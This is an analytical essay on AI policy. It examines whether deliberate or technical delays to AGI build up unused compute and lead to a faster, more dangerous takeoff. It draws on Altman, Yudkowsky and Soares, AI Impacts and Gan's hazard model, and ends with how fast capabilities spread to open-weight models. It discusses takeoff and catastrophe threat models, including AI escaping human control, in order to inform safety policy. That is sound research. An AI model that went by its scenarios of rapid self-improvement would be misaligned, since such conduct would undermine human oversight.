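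If AGI requires an insight no one has had yet, companies still buy chips for other uses, which today include running AI models that fall short of AGI. Judged by known methods, there is no gap between what these chips do and what they could do until the discovery, and then the whole gap appears at once. Sandberg worried that hardly anyone would prepare for this, since a long run of disappointments gives people little reason to maintain precautions. He mentioned deliberately slowing hardware progress as a possible safeguard but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

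A participant in the reading group objected that if hardware is cheap and useful, researchers will already be using a lot of it before they reach human-level AI. The objection is good when the new method is a better version of the old one, but weaker when the new method is different in kind. Companies can fill their data centres with language models and still find, after a breakthrough, that the same data centres could train something much more capable. The jump in capability would be smaller if chips designed for today's models ran the new method badly.

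Chip factories could keep producing under a deliberate cap on training runs. The method is known in this case, so outsiders could estimate the overhang if they knew how many chips existed. Developers would also keep finding better algorithms, but they could use these in runs below the cap, so the unused input would be mostly compute.

Much less unused computing power accumulates if governments limit chip production, because developers can keep using all the chips they have and there are few new ones to save up. The limit also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In one run of the AI Futures Model, fully automated coding arrives in 2030 by default, and halting the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delays it until 2039. Halting growth at the start of 2029 delays it only until March 2031, because by then developers already have most of the chips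 they need.

If a ban on research still allows training, companies can use new chips to train larger versions of old designs, and no compute goes unused. But easy improvements that nobody was allowed to look for will remain undiscovered until the ban ends, when researchers will have better hardware to find them with. If the ban also covers large training runs, unused chips will pile up along with the undiscovered improvements.

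Unintended delays also vary in how much unused computing power they build up. Chips pile up when a data centre has no power line, but their owner can use them only as fast as the utility connects the site. Export controls limit one country's supply of chips, so its developers use whatever they can get and have little in reserve.

A delay caused by a missing insight lets a large overhang of unused computing power build up before AGI arrives, while a compute bottleneck leaves only a small one. Deliberate delays follow the same pattern, with a cap on training runs leaving a large overhang and a limit on chips a small one. The size of the overhang therefore depends more on the cause of the delay than on whether anyone chose it. One participant in the debate over AI chips imagined the human race hibernating for twenty years and then carrying on where it had stopped. AGI would come twenty years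 later, but takeoff would be just as fast, because nothing would have accumulated.

### What five years of growth would add

*Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth in compute of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold, and Amodei guessed fourfold.

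| Input | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.5× | 525× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 7.3× |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 5× | 3,125× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3× | about 240× |
| Total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 98× |

If all these trends held, the largest run in five years would have about 760,000 times the effective compute of today's largest. Small errors in the yearly rates make a large difference. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for yearly growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold, which compounds over five years to between about 1,000-fold and almost 8,000-fold.

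Far less than this would pile up during a delay, because some of the growth comes from longer training runs and higher spending, which nobody can store. An older analysis by Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold), so longer training accounted for about a third of it. At that rate, a three-month run would grow to more than two years after five years. A company that decides against a larger run has not bought the chips for it and can spend the money elsewhere.

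The number of chips in the world is a better guide to the overhang. Total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, about as fast as quarterly sales. If the sales trend continued for five years, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could do a training run of the same length with about 100 times as much compute. Training compute normally grows fivefold a year, so an increase of that size would take a little under three years. A five-year cap on training runs would therefore allow a later jump equal to about three years of normal growth, if the cap did not reduce demand for chips.

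The next table applies this calculation to several rules, assuming that each rule lasts five years, that there was no overhang at the start, and that the largest permitted run stays the same size. The last column compares the largest run a developer could start after five years to the largest run the rule allowed, adjusted for any algorithmic gains the rule kept developers from using.

| Rule | Growth in available chips | Algorithmic gains kept out of use | Overhang at the end |
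|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of runs | 98× | None | About 100× |
| Cap on the size of runs, ban on algorithms research | 98× | None, because nobody finds them | About 100× |
| Ceiling on models' capability | 98× | Up to 240× | Up to about 24,000× |
| Cap on the size of runs, chip output held at today's rate | 5.6× | None | About 6× |
| Cap on the size of runs, no new chips | None | None | None |

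The 5.6 figure comes from the growth of chip sales. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, all the chips sold so far amount to about thirteen months of sales at the current rate. If sales then stayed at that rate for five years and no old chips wore out, the total would grow to 5.6 times its present size.

The capability ceiling has the largest figure because developers can't use better chips or algorithms to make more capable models, only to make permitted models cheaper. The common limit Pachocki proposed is a rule of this kind. The true figure would probably be well below 24,000, since researchers who can't train stronger models would find fewer improvements, and some improvements work only at large scale. Even so, a limit on capability would leave more unused than a limit on compute.

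Short delays add very little unused computing power. If sales follow their trend, the stock of chips grows by about 11 per cent in six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's postponement.

Chips can also run finished models, and that capacity is growing faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate it would grow about 2,000-fold in five years. A delay that left present models in use would accustom people to many more AI agents, but when a more capable model arrived, it could be run on that capacity instead.

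### The argument for arriving early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for not waiting in his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, because an early AGI seemed to make coordination easier and would leave less unused computing power to speed up the takeoff. He also argued that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand AI and regulate it.

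Others argued that the supply of compute might jump because of a new chip technology or a sudden influx of investment, and that a moratorium on large training runs would directly add to the overhang of unused compute. The leading company might therefore do better to use up the available compute as it goes. This would bring AGI sooner but make takeoff last longer, and time during takeoff might be worth more than time before it.

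This reasoning works best when AI is delayed by a missing insight. Chips accumulate every year until the discovery, so fewer would be available to use it if the discovery came earlier. But this is a reason to look for the insight sooner, not to buy more chips. Sandberg thought finding it sooner would be very hard, because if it were easy, someone would already have found it.

If compute is the bottleneck, an early arrival has no clear advantage, because developers who are using all the compute they can get will have little in reserve whenever AGI arrives. Critics of Altman's post also argued that if AGI came within a few years, companies would still have had plenty of room to spend more. Current figures support this. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the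 precision common in training. Running at a third of its peak speed for 100 days, it could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI overview listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly an eighth as much. Companies rarely publish these numbers, and newer runs may have narrowed the difference.

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the supply of chips has grown 2.5-fold. Part of the difference comes from longer runs, and the rest comes from the largest runs using a growing share of the world's chips. If that continued, an AGI that was late because it needed more compute would have less spare compute available than one that arrived now. Altman's expectation that overhang grows with time would then be wrong for that kind of delay.

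The argument does apply to a deliberate delay that caps training runs and leaves chip production alone. Altman's own post suggests that leading developers may one day need to agree to something similar, a limit on how fast the compute for new models grows. Chips would pile up under such an agreement unless it also covered their production. Governments that want a delay could therefore address Altman's objection by limiting chips, although in some respects that would be harder to enforce than a rule for a few companies.

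### The reply by Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument for racing ahead to avoid a hardware overhang on their book's website, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. They call racing ahead suicidal because, they say, nobody is close to knowing how to make AI care about what its designers intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that using every chip would keep progress gradual. The step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual for the humans involved, but too fast for other animals to adapt in any meaningful way. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might likewise discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to think thousands of times faster than people. They think there is plenty of room for such discoveries, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity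 as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb.

This gap can remain after AGI even when developers have left no chips unused. If it is large, takeoff may be fast after a compute-limited delay too, and Altman's policy would not provide the slow takeoff it is meant to provide. Nobody can measure the gap in advance, though, and the comparison with the brain gives only a rough idea of what is physically possible. Even if the gap is large, idle chips would not be harmless, because better algorithms could use them too.

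Yudkowsky and Soares add that training an AI may take much more hardware than running it. Once training ends, the same chips can run copies of the AI. In a hypothetical case where training used a million chips and each copy needed ten, the developer could run 100,000 copies. Sandberg's 2010 argument compared the available hardware with what one AI needs to run, so his hardware-limited case left little to spare. When training takes much more hardware than running, a developer can have a large reserve for running copies without any delay. A deliberate delay would add to that reserve only if it let chips accumulate.

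Even if progress were gradual, they don't think people would learn to make AIs safe by encountering ever smarter ones as fast as possible. Soares has argued that alignment takes serial effort, meaning work in which one step has to wait for another. OpenAI said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The two sides disagree about how people learn to align AI, and knowing how many chips are unused would not resolve that disagreement.

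Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from Altman's later behaviour that his worry about overhang was an excuse for going fast. A year after his post, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand chip production, and in 2025 OpenAI made computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion. The chip plans are good evidence that Altman gave his own argument little weight, but the argument could still be right.

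A defender could reasonably answer that, if compute is the bottleneck, new chips go straight into use before AGI, so developers learn from each step and no reserve builds up. But more factories would let compute grow faster during takeoff, the stage Altman wanted to slow down. If an insight is still missing, the same factories add to the stock of chips available when someone finds it.

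## What happens when a deliberate delay ends?

When a cap on training runs ends, developers can use the chips they accumulated under it for much larger runs. Some critics of pausing conclude that a pause would be less useful than it looks, because developers would soon make up part of the lost progress. Others conclude that a pause would do harm and that steady progress would be safer.

At Epoch AI's growth rates, the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 16-fold during a three-year cap on training runs, while the largest run would normally have grown 125-fold. A 16-fold jump in the largest run equals about 1.7 years of its normal growth. If developers needed six months to make that jump after the cap ended, they would be about 1.8 years behind schedule instead of three, so the rebound would cancel 40 per cent of the delay.

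*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, identifies two further assumptions behind the larger claim. The first is that most progress on alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that the rebound will be so fast that researchers know less about alignment when AI reaches a given level than they would have known without the pause. The writer grants the first for the sake of argument and disputes the second.

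A rebound can reduce the time for work on strong models only if it is shorter than the takeoff it replaces. People who expect the most useful safety work to happen near the end usually expect that period to last a couple of years at most. Researchers would therefore lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year. The writer doubts that anyone could do it that quickly.

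A short rebound doesn't by itself make a pause harmful. Suppose researchers would have 24 months with increasingly strong models without a pause. A three-year pause gives them 36 extra months with today's models, then a six-month rebound with increasingly strong models. They lose 18 months with strong models and gain 36 with weaker ones, so the pause sets alignment back only if a month with strong models is worth more than two months with weaker ones. Some researchers believe it is worth far more, but then the case against pausing depends on that belief as much as on the overhang.

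The post also points out that critics tend to assume they know which level of capability is dangerous. If the dangerous level is lower than they think, steady progress would reach it during the years when a pause would have held AI back.

### Would the inputs keep growing?

According to the post, the rebound would probably be slow, mainly because a pause would cut demand for everything AI progress needs. Chip companies would spend less on new designs and factories. Investors would fund less research, AI companies would build less of the infrastructure for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the remaining work also has to happen in sequence, so extra chips would not let developers skip it.

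Commenters on the post disagreed about chips. Nvidia, the main supplier, sold graphics cards to gamers long before AI companies became its customers, and people would want to run existing models during a pause. One commenter added that existing commitments would keep chip research going for a few years, and that people would stay out of the field only if the whole world expected a long pause. Another thought the post was right about a pause on all AI research but considered such a pause unrealistic, and estimated that capping only the largest training runs would leave 90 per cent of the overhang problem.

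Both sides cited the chip shortage of 2023. The writer took it as evidence that manufacturers invest cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying. A commenter replied that factories take time to build and that a company with a near-monopoly has reasons to limit supply. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, an opinion column, reports that supply problems are still holding companies back, and that OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to free compute for other work.

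A chip shortage makes it more likely that chips would keep accumulating under a cap on training, because companies that can't get enough chips to serve their customers would keep buying them even if nobody could start a larger training run. The post's argument is stronger for a strict pause that also removes existing models from use, because much of the demand would then disappear. When a cap ended, though, developers would have to divert chips from serving paying customers to train something larger, which could slow the rebound a little.

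### Checking the 32,000-fold jump

One commenter calculated that the first large training run after a three-year pause would be about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it. The calculation assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics card during the pause, each four times better than the last, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute. Algorithms had improved at least as fast as hardware, which gave another factor of 64. Companies would also double what they were willing to spend each year, for a factor of 8.

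The chip factor is far too high. Nvidia released the RTX 3090 in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025. Generations therefore come more than two years apart, and only one or two would arrive during a three-year pause. Each has also brought less than a fourfold gain. By Nvidia's specifications, the 4090 performs about 2.3 times as many standard-precision operations a second as the 3090, and the 5090 about 1.3 times as many as the 4090. AI models can speed up by more than that, because newer chips also handle less precise numbers and move data faster. At Epoch AI's rate for AI chips in general, a dollar would buy only about 3.3 times as much compute after three years.

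| Factor over three years | Commenter's figure | At Epoch AI's recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms | 64 | about 27 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 43 |
| All three multiplied | about 32,000 | about 3,800 |

The commenter's factor for algorithms is at the top of the range of published estimates, about 22 to 64 over three years, but the factor for spending is too low. The corrected total of 3,800 is close to what three years of uninterrupted progress would bring, so even a complete rebound would only return AI to its old trend. A 32,000-fold jump would put AI well past that trend, and there is no reason to expect a pause to cause one.

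A complete rebound is also unlikely, because a developer who suddenly wants to spend 43 times as much has to find the chips, and the world's stock will have grown only about 16-fold. The commenter's factors for chips and spending imply a run with 512 times as much compute. That run would need to last much longer or use about 32 times as large a share of the world's chips as the largest run uses now.

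A three-year ceiling on capability, which also holds back algorithmic gains, could leave an overhang of up to about 420-fold. Even the 16-fold overhang after a cap on the size of training runs is large. On a logarithmic scale, it is about two thirds of a 64-fold increase, and the commenter put the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at somewhat under 64-fold.

### The search for precedents

If pauses usually ended in rapid catch-up, there should be examples in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for cases where a clear trend stopped and then grew quickly until it had caught up. The search covered several hundred graphs from two collections of historical data: 21 case studies of possible sudden jumps in technology, and a database with 135 entries, most of them recording costs and production over time.

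Besides a matching graph, the study required the stop to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the later growth to be driven by better inputs. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and then allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work, and apart from one new record in 1947, it did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and over the next two years the record rose extremely fast, though it stalled again before quite reaching the old trend. The most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, so someone might have used a jet engine earlier if more money had been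 at stake.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while production methods elsewhere kept improving. AI Impacts found no good data on the cost of drinks before and after the ban, but people drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates say looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s. If they expected costs to rebound fully to the old trend, they would predict reactors a million times cheaper.

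Some readers have proposed the limits on battleships that the great powers accepted after the Washington Naval Conference as an example of a deliberate delay that ended. The limits lapsed in 1936, and the United States then built warships, especially aircraft carriers, very quickly. But it was soon fighting a war, which would have caused a build-up anyway, and the figures for naval tonnage are too unreliable to separate the effect of the war from the effect of the limits ending.

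AI Impacts concluded that after a temporary pause, AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or a slower one than catch up. It offered three speculative explanations for why past technologies had not rebounded after pauses. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. When guidelines replaced the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research a year later, researchers still faced stricter rules than before the moratorium. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people, who may not return. Third, if the paused technology is a major buyer of its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly during the pause.

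The most important objection, raised in a reader's comment on the AI Impacts study, is that AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. A company could buy the cheaper chips as soon as a pause ended. Most technologies are instead limited by research on the technology itself, so little can accumulate while that research is stopped. After a ten-year pause in reactor research, for example, the missing research would still have to be done.

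The objection is persuasive for part of AI progress. If software accounts for about half of that progress, as one guess quoted earlier suggests, then chips can restore only the other half. The land speed record supports the objection more than it first seems to. Jet engines kept improving because air forces paid for them, and during a cap on training, customers who run existing models would likewise keep paying for chips.

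The study also doesn't report how many of its several hundred graphs include a pause that had an outside cause and during which the main input kept improving. One partial rebound in fifty such pauses would mean rebounds are rare, but one in three would be very little evidence of how often they happen. The historical record is a reason to doubt confident predictions of a jump, but it is weak evidence about a cap on AI training in particular.

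### Gan's model of a pause

We cannot tell from history whether a rebound would be dangerous, because faster cars and cheaper reactors did not threaten to escape human control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, addresses the question with a calculation for one AI company during takeoff.

The model measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 (an AI that fully automates coding) to 1 (one that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Capability grows at this speed:

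speed = φ(F) × √(compute used for capability research)

Because of the square root, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of progress. The company's compute doubles every six months, and without regulation half of it goes to capability research. The factor φ(F), which represents AI systems speeding up AI research, rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Progress therefore accelerates, and the company covers the upper half of the scale in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

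Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger at any moment shrinks as S grows:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

In the brackets, h(F) is the monthly state hazard of a model of that capability, and k(F) × speed is the step hazard. Gan adds up both hazards over the takeoff to get a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed that probability is 75 per cent (H = 1.386), and each kind of hazard contributes half of H.

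To isolate the rebound, Gan supposes that safety research yields nothing, so S stays at zero. The total step hazard over the takeoff is then the same at any speed, because a company that moves twice as fast has twice the monthly step hazard for half as many months. Only the state hazard depends on timing. A pause adds to it by keeping the company at its current model for extra months, but compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow.

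Gan's equation for the change in cumulative hazard subtracts the second effect from the first:

ΔH = δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × C / (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

δ is the length of the pause in months and F\* is the capability at which the company waits, so the first term is the exposure while waiting. The integral from F\* to 1 is the exposure saved afterwards. In it, t₀(F) is the month in which the company would reach capability F at full speed, and t₀′(F) is the time it would spend there. The final fraction is the share of that time that the rebound saves. It depends on γ, the growth rate of research capacity, and C, the extra capacity gained by waiting.

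For a 12-month pause at the start, C equals 1, because the company's compute quadruples in a year and its research speed doubles. The fraction is 1/2 at the beginning of the scale and about 26 per cent at the end. Takeoff takes about 11.2 months after the pause instead of 18, so the company finishes only 5.2 months late.

In the first model, the state hazard is 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. The faster takeoff afterwards reduces it by 0.201, for a net change of −0.173. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70.3 per cent.

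Here the whole benefit of a pause comes from the rebound, which people who worry about overhang expect to make a pause worse. If compute stopped growing during the pause, there would be no rebound. The year of waiting would then add 0.0282 with no offsetting reduction, and the probability would rise by about 0.7 points. Under these assumptions, if a sceptic is right that a pause would cut chip production enough to prevent a rebound, the pause would not help.

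### Late pauses and slowdowns

The benefit of a pause depends on when the company starts it. Later models are more dangerous to have in operation, so a later pause adds more risk while it lasts, but the exposure it avoids afterwards changes little. A 12-month pause has no net effect on risk if it starts at month 12.8. Starting later raises the risk, by 7.7 points at month 15.

A slowdown can be worse than a pause. Under AI Futures Project's rule, companies must reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which leaves less for capability research. Gan calls these minimums compute floors and sets the remainder at 7.7 per cent of the company's compute, so that takeoff lasts 30 months. The company then spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones near the end. If safety research has no effect, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe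 by 5.4 percentage points. The rule that companies may use only older models in AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most where the latest models are improving fastest.

| If safety research yields nothing | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 points | −2.3 points |
| Latest month at which such a pause still helps | 12.8 | 30.0 |
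| Compute floors | +5.4 points | +1.7 points |
| Only older models in AI research | +16.8 points | +14.5 points |

These results do not count against slowdowns in general. When Gan uses a value for safety research productivity fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, the floors lower the probability by almost 59 percentage points, and a pause that moves research compute to safety lowers it by about 55. A rebound changes the probability by much less.

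Gan emphasises that the inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of only 5 to 10 per cent, though for a broader question. The even split between state and step hazard is an illustrative choice. The model also assumes that the danger ends once takeoff is complete, and that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule. The figure of 4.72 is therefore exact only within the scenario, but the underlying comparison, between exposure while waiting and exposure saved afterwards, doesn't depend on the numbers. Gan used AI to check the algebra and write the simulation code.

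### When speed itself is dangerous

A rebound looks good in the model because step hazard is assumed to be proportional to speed. Gan says the worry about overhang enters through this assumption. If hazard rose more than proportionally, a faster takeoff could add danger.

Making a year's worth of AI progress in the month after a delay ends could easily be worse than making it over a full year. A company moving that fast may test each model less, and may train a much stronger one before anyone has noticed what was wrong with the last. Regulators and outside experts would also have less time to react.

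If monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed and the rest of Gan's scenario is unchanged, including the 75 per cent risk at full speed, the 12-month pause raises the probability of catastrophe to about 77.7 per cent. After the pause, the company moves between 1.35 and 2 times as fast as it would have done at each level, which adds about 0.287 to the cumulative hazard. The waiting still adds 0.0282 and the shorter exposure still removes 0.201, so the net increase is about 0.114. The pause would leave the risk unchanged if step hazard rose with roughly the 1.6th power of speed.

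Whether a delay helps or hurts therefore depends on how much danger increases with the speed of AI progress, which nobody has measured. The overhang objection can be correct even if safety research achieves nothing, as long as speed is dangerous enough in itself. If safety research works, a rebound also does harm by leaving fewer months to learn between one model and the next.

### Ending a pause gradually

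A government that controls the end of a pause can prevent a rebound. In Gan's scenario, a company that has waited a year has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50. If a rule held capability research to that share, capabilities would advance at their original speed, exactly a year late. The company could use the rest of its compute for safety research or customers.

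Gan finds that with productive safety research, a 12-month pause at the start followed by this kind of controlled restart leaves a 15 per cent probability of catastrophe. A similar pause that starts six weeks into takeoff and ends with half of all compute returning to capability research leaves 20 per cent. The starting dates differ slightly, so the restart doesn't explain the whole gap. If safety research yields nothing, the controlled restart is the worse choice in Gan's basic model because it prolongs exposure to the hazard. It becomes the better choice if the hazard rises steeply enough with the speed of progress.

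A controlled restart requires rules that stay in force after the pause ends. In the history AI Impacts describes, governments that lift a ban usually keep some restrictions, which is encouraging. An international agreement might end in a less orderly way. Gan cites a warning from AI Futures Project that compute left unused under such an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. If the agreement collapses because one country cheats or a war begins, every government will want its developers to use all their chips at once, and nobody will enforce a gradual return.

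### Rebounds after a technical delay

Technical delays can also end in a burst of progress, and the historical evidence for this is better than the evidence for rebounds after bans. In the AI Impacts study, the graph that looked most like an overhang showed the capacity of optical cables. Capacity grew steadily, stopped, and then rose rapidly until it returned to its old trend. No law or war caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one important change in design, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it came later and brought a larger gain. Progress in particle accelerators has also slowed as a design reached its limits, then sped up when physicists found a better one.

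The study excludes these cases because it is about policy. They are the closest match to AI that is late because of a missing insight. They also show that a burst can follow a technical delay without any stored input, since several improvements may become useful at the same time.

Recent AI progress drew on resources that already existed, though no one had held AI back on purpose. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Those chips suited the training of language models, chip factories could easily switch to new designs, and a vast amount of text was already in digital form. Once developers knew how to use these resources, they could expand quickly, though the expansion has taken years and companies now complain of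 a shortage.

A future insight could release far more compute, and Gan's comparison would apply here too. The company would pass through each dangerous level quickly, which would reduce state hazard, but the speed might itself be dangerous. Nobody would know in advance when the insight would come, so governments would probably have no cap or compute share in place to slow the restart.

If AI is late because compute is scarce, developers will already be using the chips they have, so they will have little spare compute to drive a rebound.

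## Does a later arrival put powerful AI in more hands?

If advanced AI arrives later, many more groups may be able to build it, because the cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some opponents of a pause conclude that waiting would put powerful AI in the hands of reckless or hostile groups, but that depends on what is delaying AI.

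### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that a developer gets from spending i dollars on training as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so each year the same money buys a better model and the same performance costs less.

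When a company publishes its methods, others can use its improvements, though companies now publish less. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when they leak, when employees change jobs, and when other researchers rediscover them. A developer can also release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't undo the release.

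If training a model with a given capability costs $1 billion now and the cost falls threefold a year, it will be about $4 million after five years. If the cost falls sixfold a year, it will be about $130,000, which a small company or a criminal gang could pay.

The threefold figure comes mainly from work on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale and finds somewhat faster efficiency gains than earlier work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

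The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. For each of several levels of ability, MIRI fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and on a weighted average of the lines it falls about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

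| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | $1 billion capability after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older estimates for pretraining | $111 million | $4.1 million |
| 6× | Illustration | $28 million | $130,000 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation for one year | $2.5 million | $310 |

The highest rates probably can't last five years, because it is hard to believe that a model costing a billion dollars today will cost $310 by then. They may also overstate current progress. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is, and a commenter on MIRI's full post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, considers its figure an overestimate. However, the table leaves out cheaper chips, which would divide each five-year figure by about seven if they kept improving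 at their recent rate.

Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. In an early case of training on a stronger model's output, called distillation, the new model kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. Some designs also save more compute in larger runs. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. During a delay, costs may fall more slowly, because there may be no stronger model to distil and no larger run in which to use such a design.

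### More access, but also better leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor gets more performance for the same money. They took the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to the amount of data a model needs.

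Suppose a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual have budgets that never change. As training gets cheaper, the large company is the first to build a model with some new capability. The firm builds one later and the individual later still, so all three end up with the capability, but by then the large company has much better models and still leads.

In practice, leading developers also raise their budgets, which widens the gap. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation might make up for a several-fold difference in compute, but Epoch AI doubts that it can fully make up for a tenfold one.

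The gap between leading and smaller developers closes when leaders reach a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which more spending brought almost no improvement and smaller developers could catch up. A legal limit on capability would probably have the same effect, since leaders would have to stop at the limit while falling costs brought others up to it. A technical plateau, in which larger training runs no longer help, would probably do the same. If AGI is late only because it needs more compute, there is no ceiling, and leaders keep improving until they reach AGI.

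Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the most expensive models. The leaders then have some time to find the danger and use their better models to build defences, for example by repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A ceiling removes this advantage, because the defenders' models are then no better than the attackers'.

### The present lag

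Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how long new AI capabilities take to become widely available. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber-attack skills at six to seven months in October 2026.

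Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar lag in mid-2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

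Public tests may make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the real gap is almost twice what the public ones show, which would make a four-month lag seven or eight months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

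scaling01 also points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these figures measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as open models are now. Estimating how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones requires a forecast. If the leaders paused, open-weight developers would have no newer models to learn from and might need longer than the measured lag, although the level they had to reach would stop rising.

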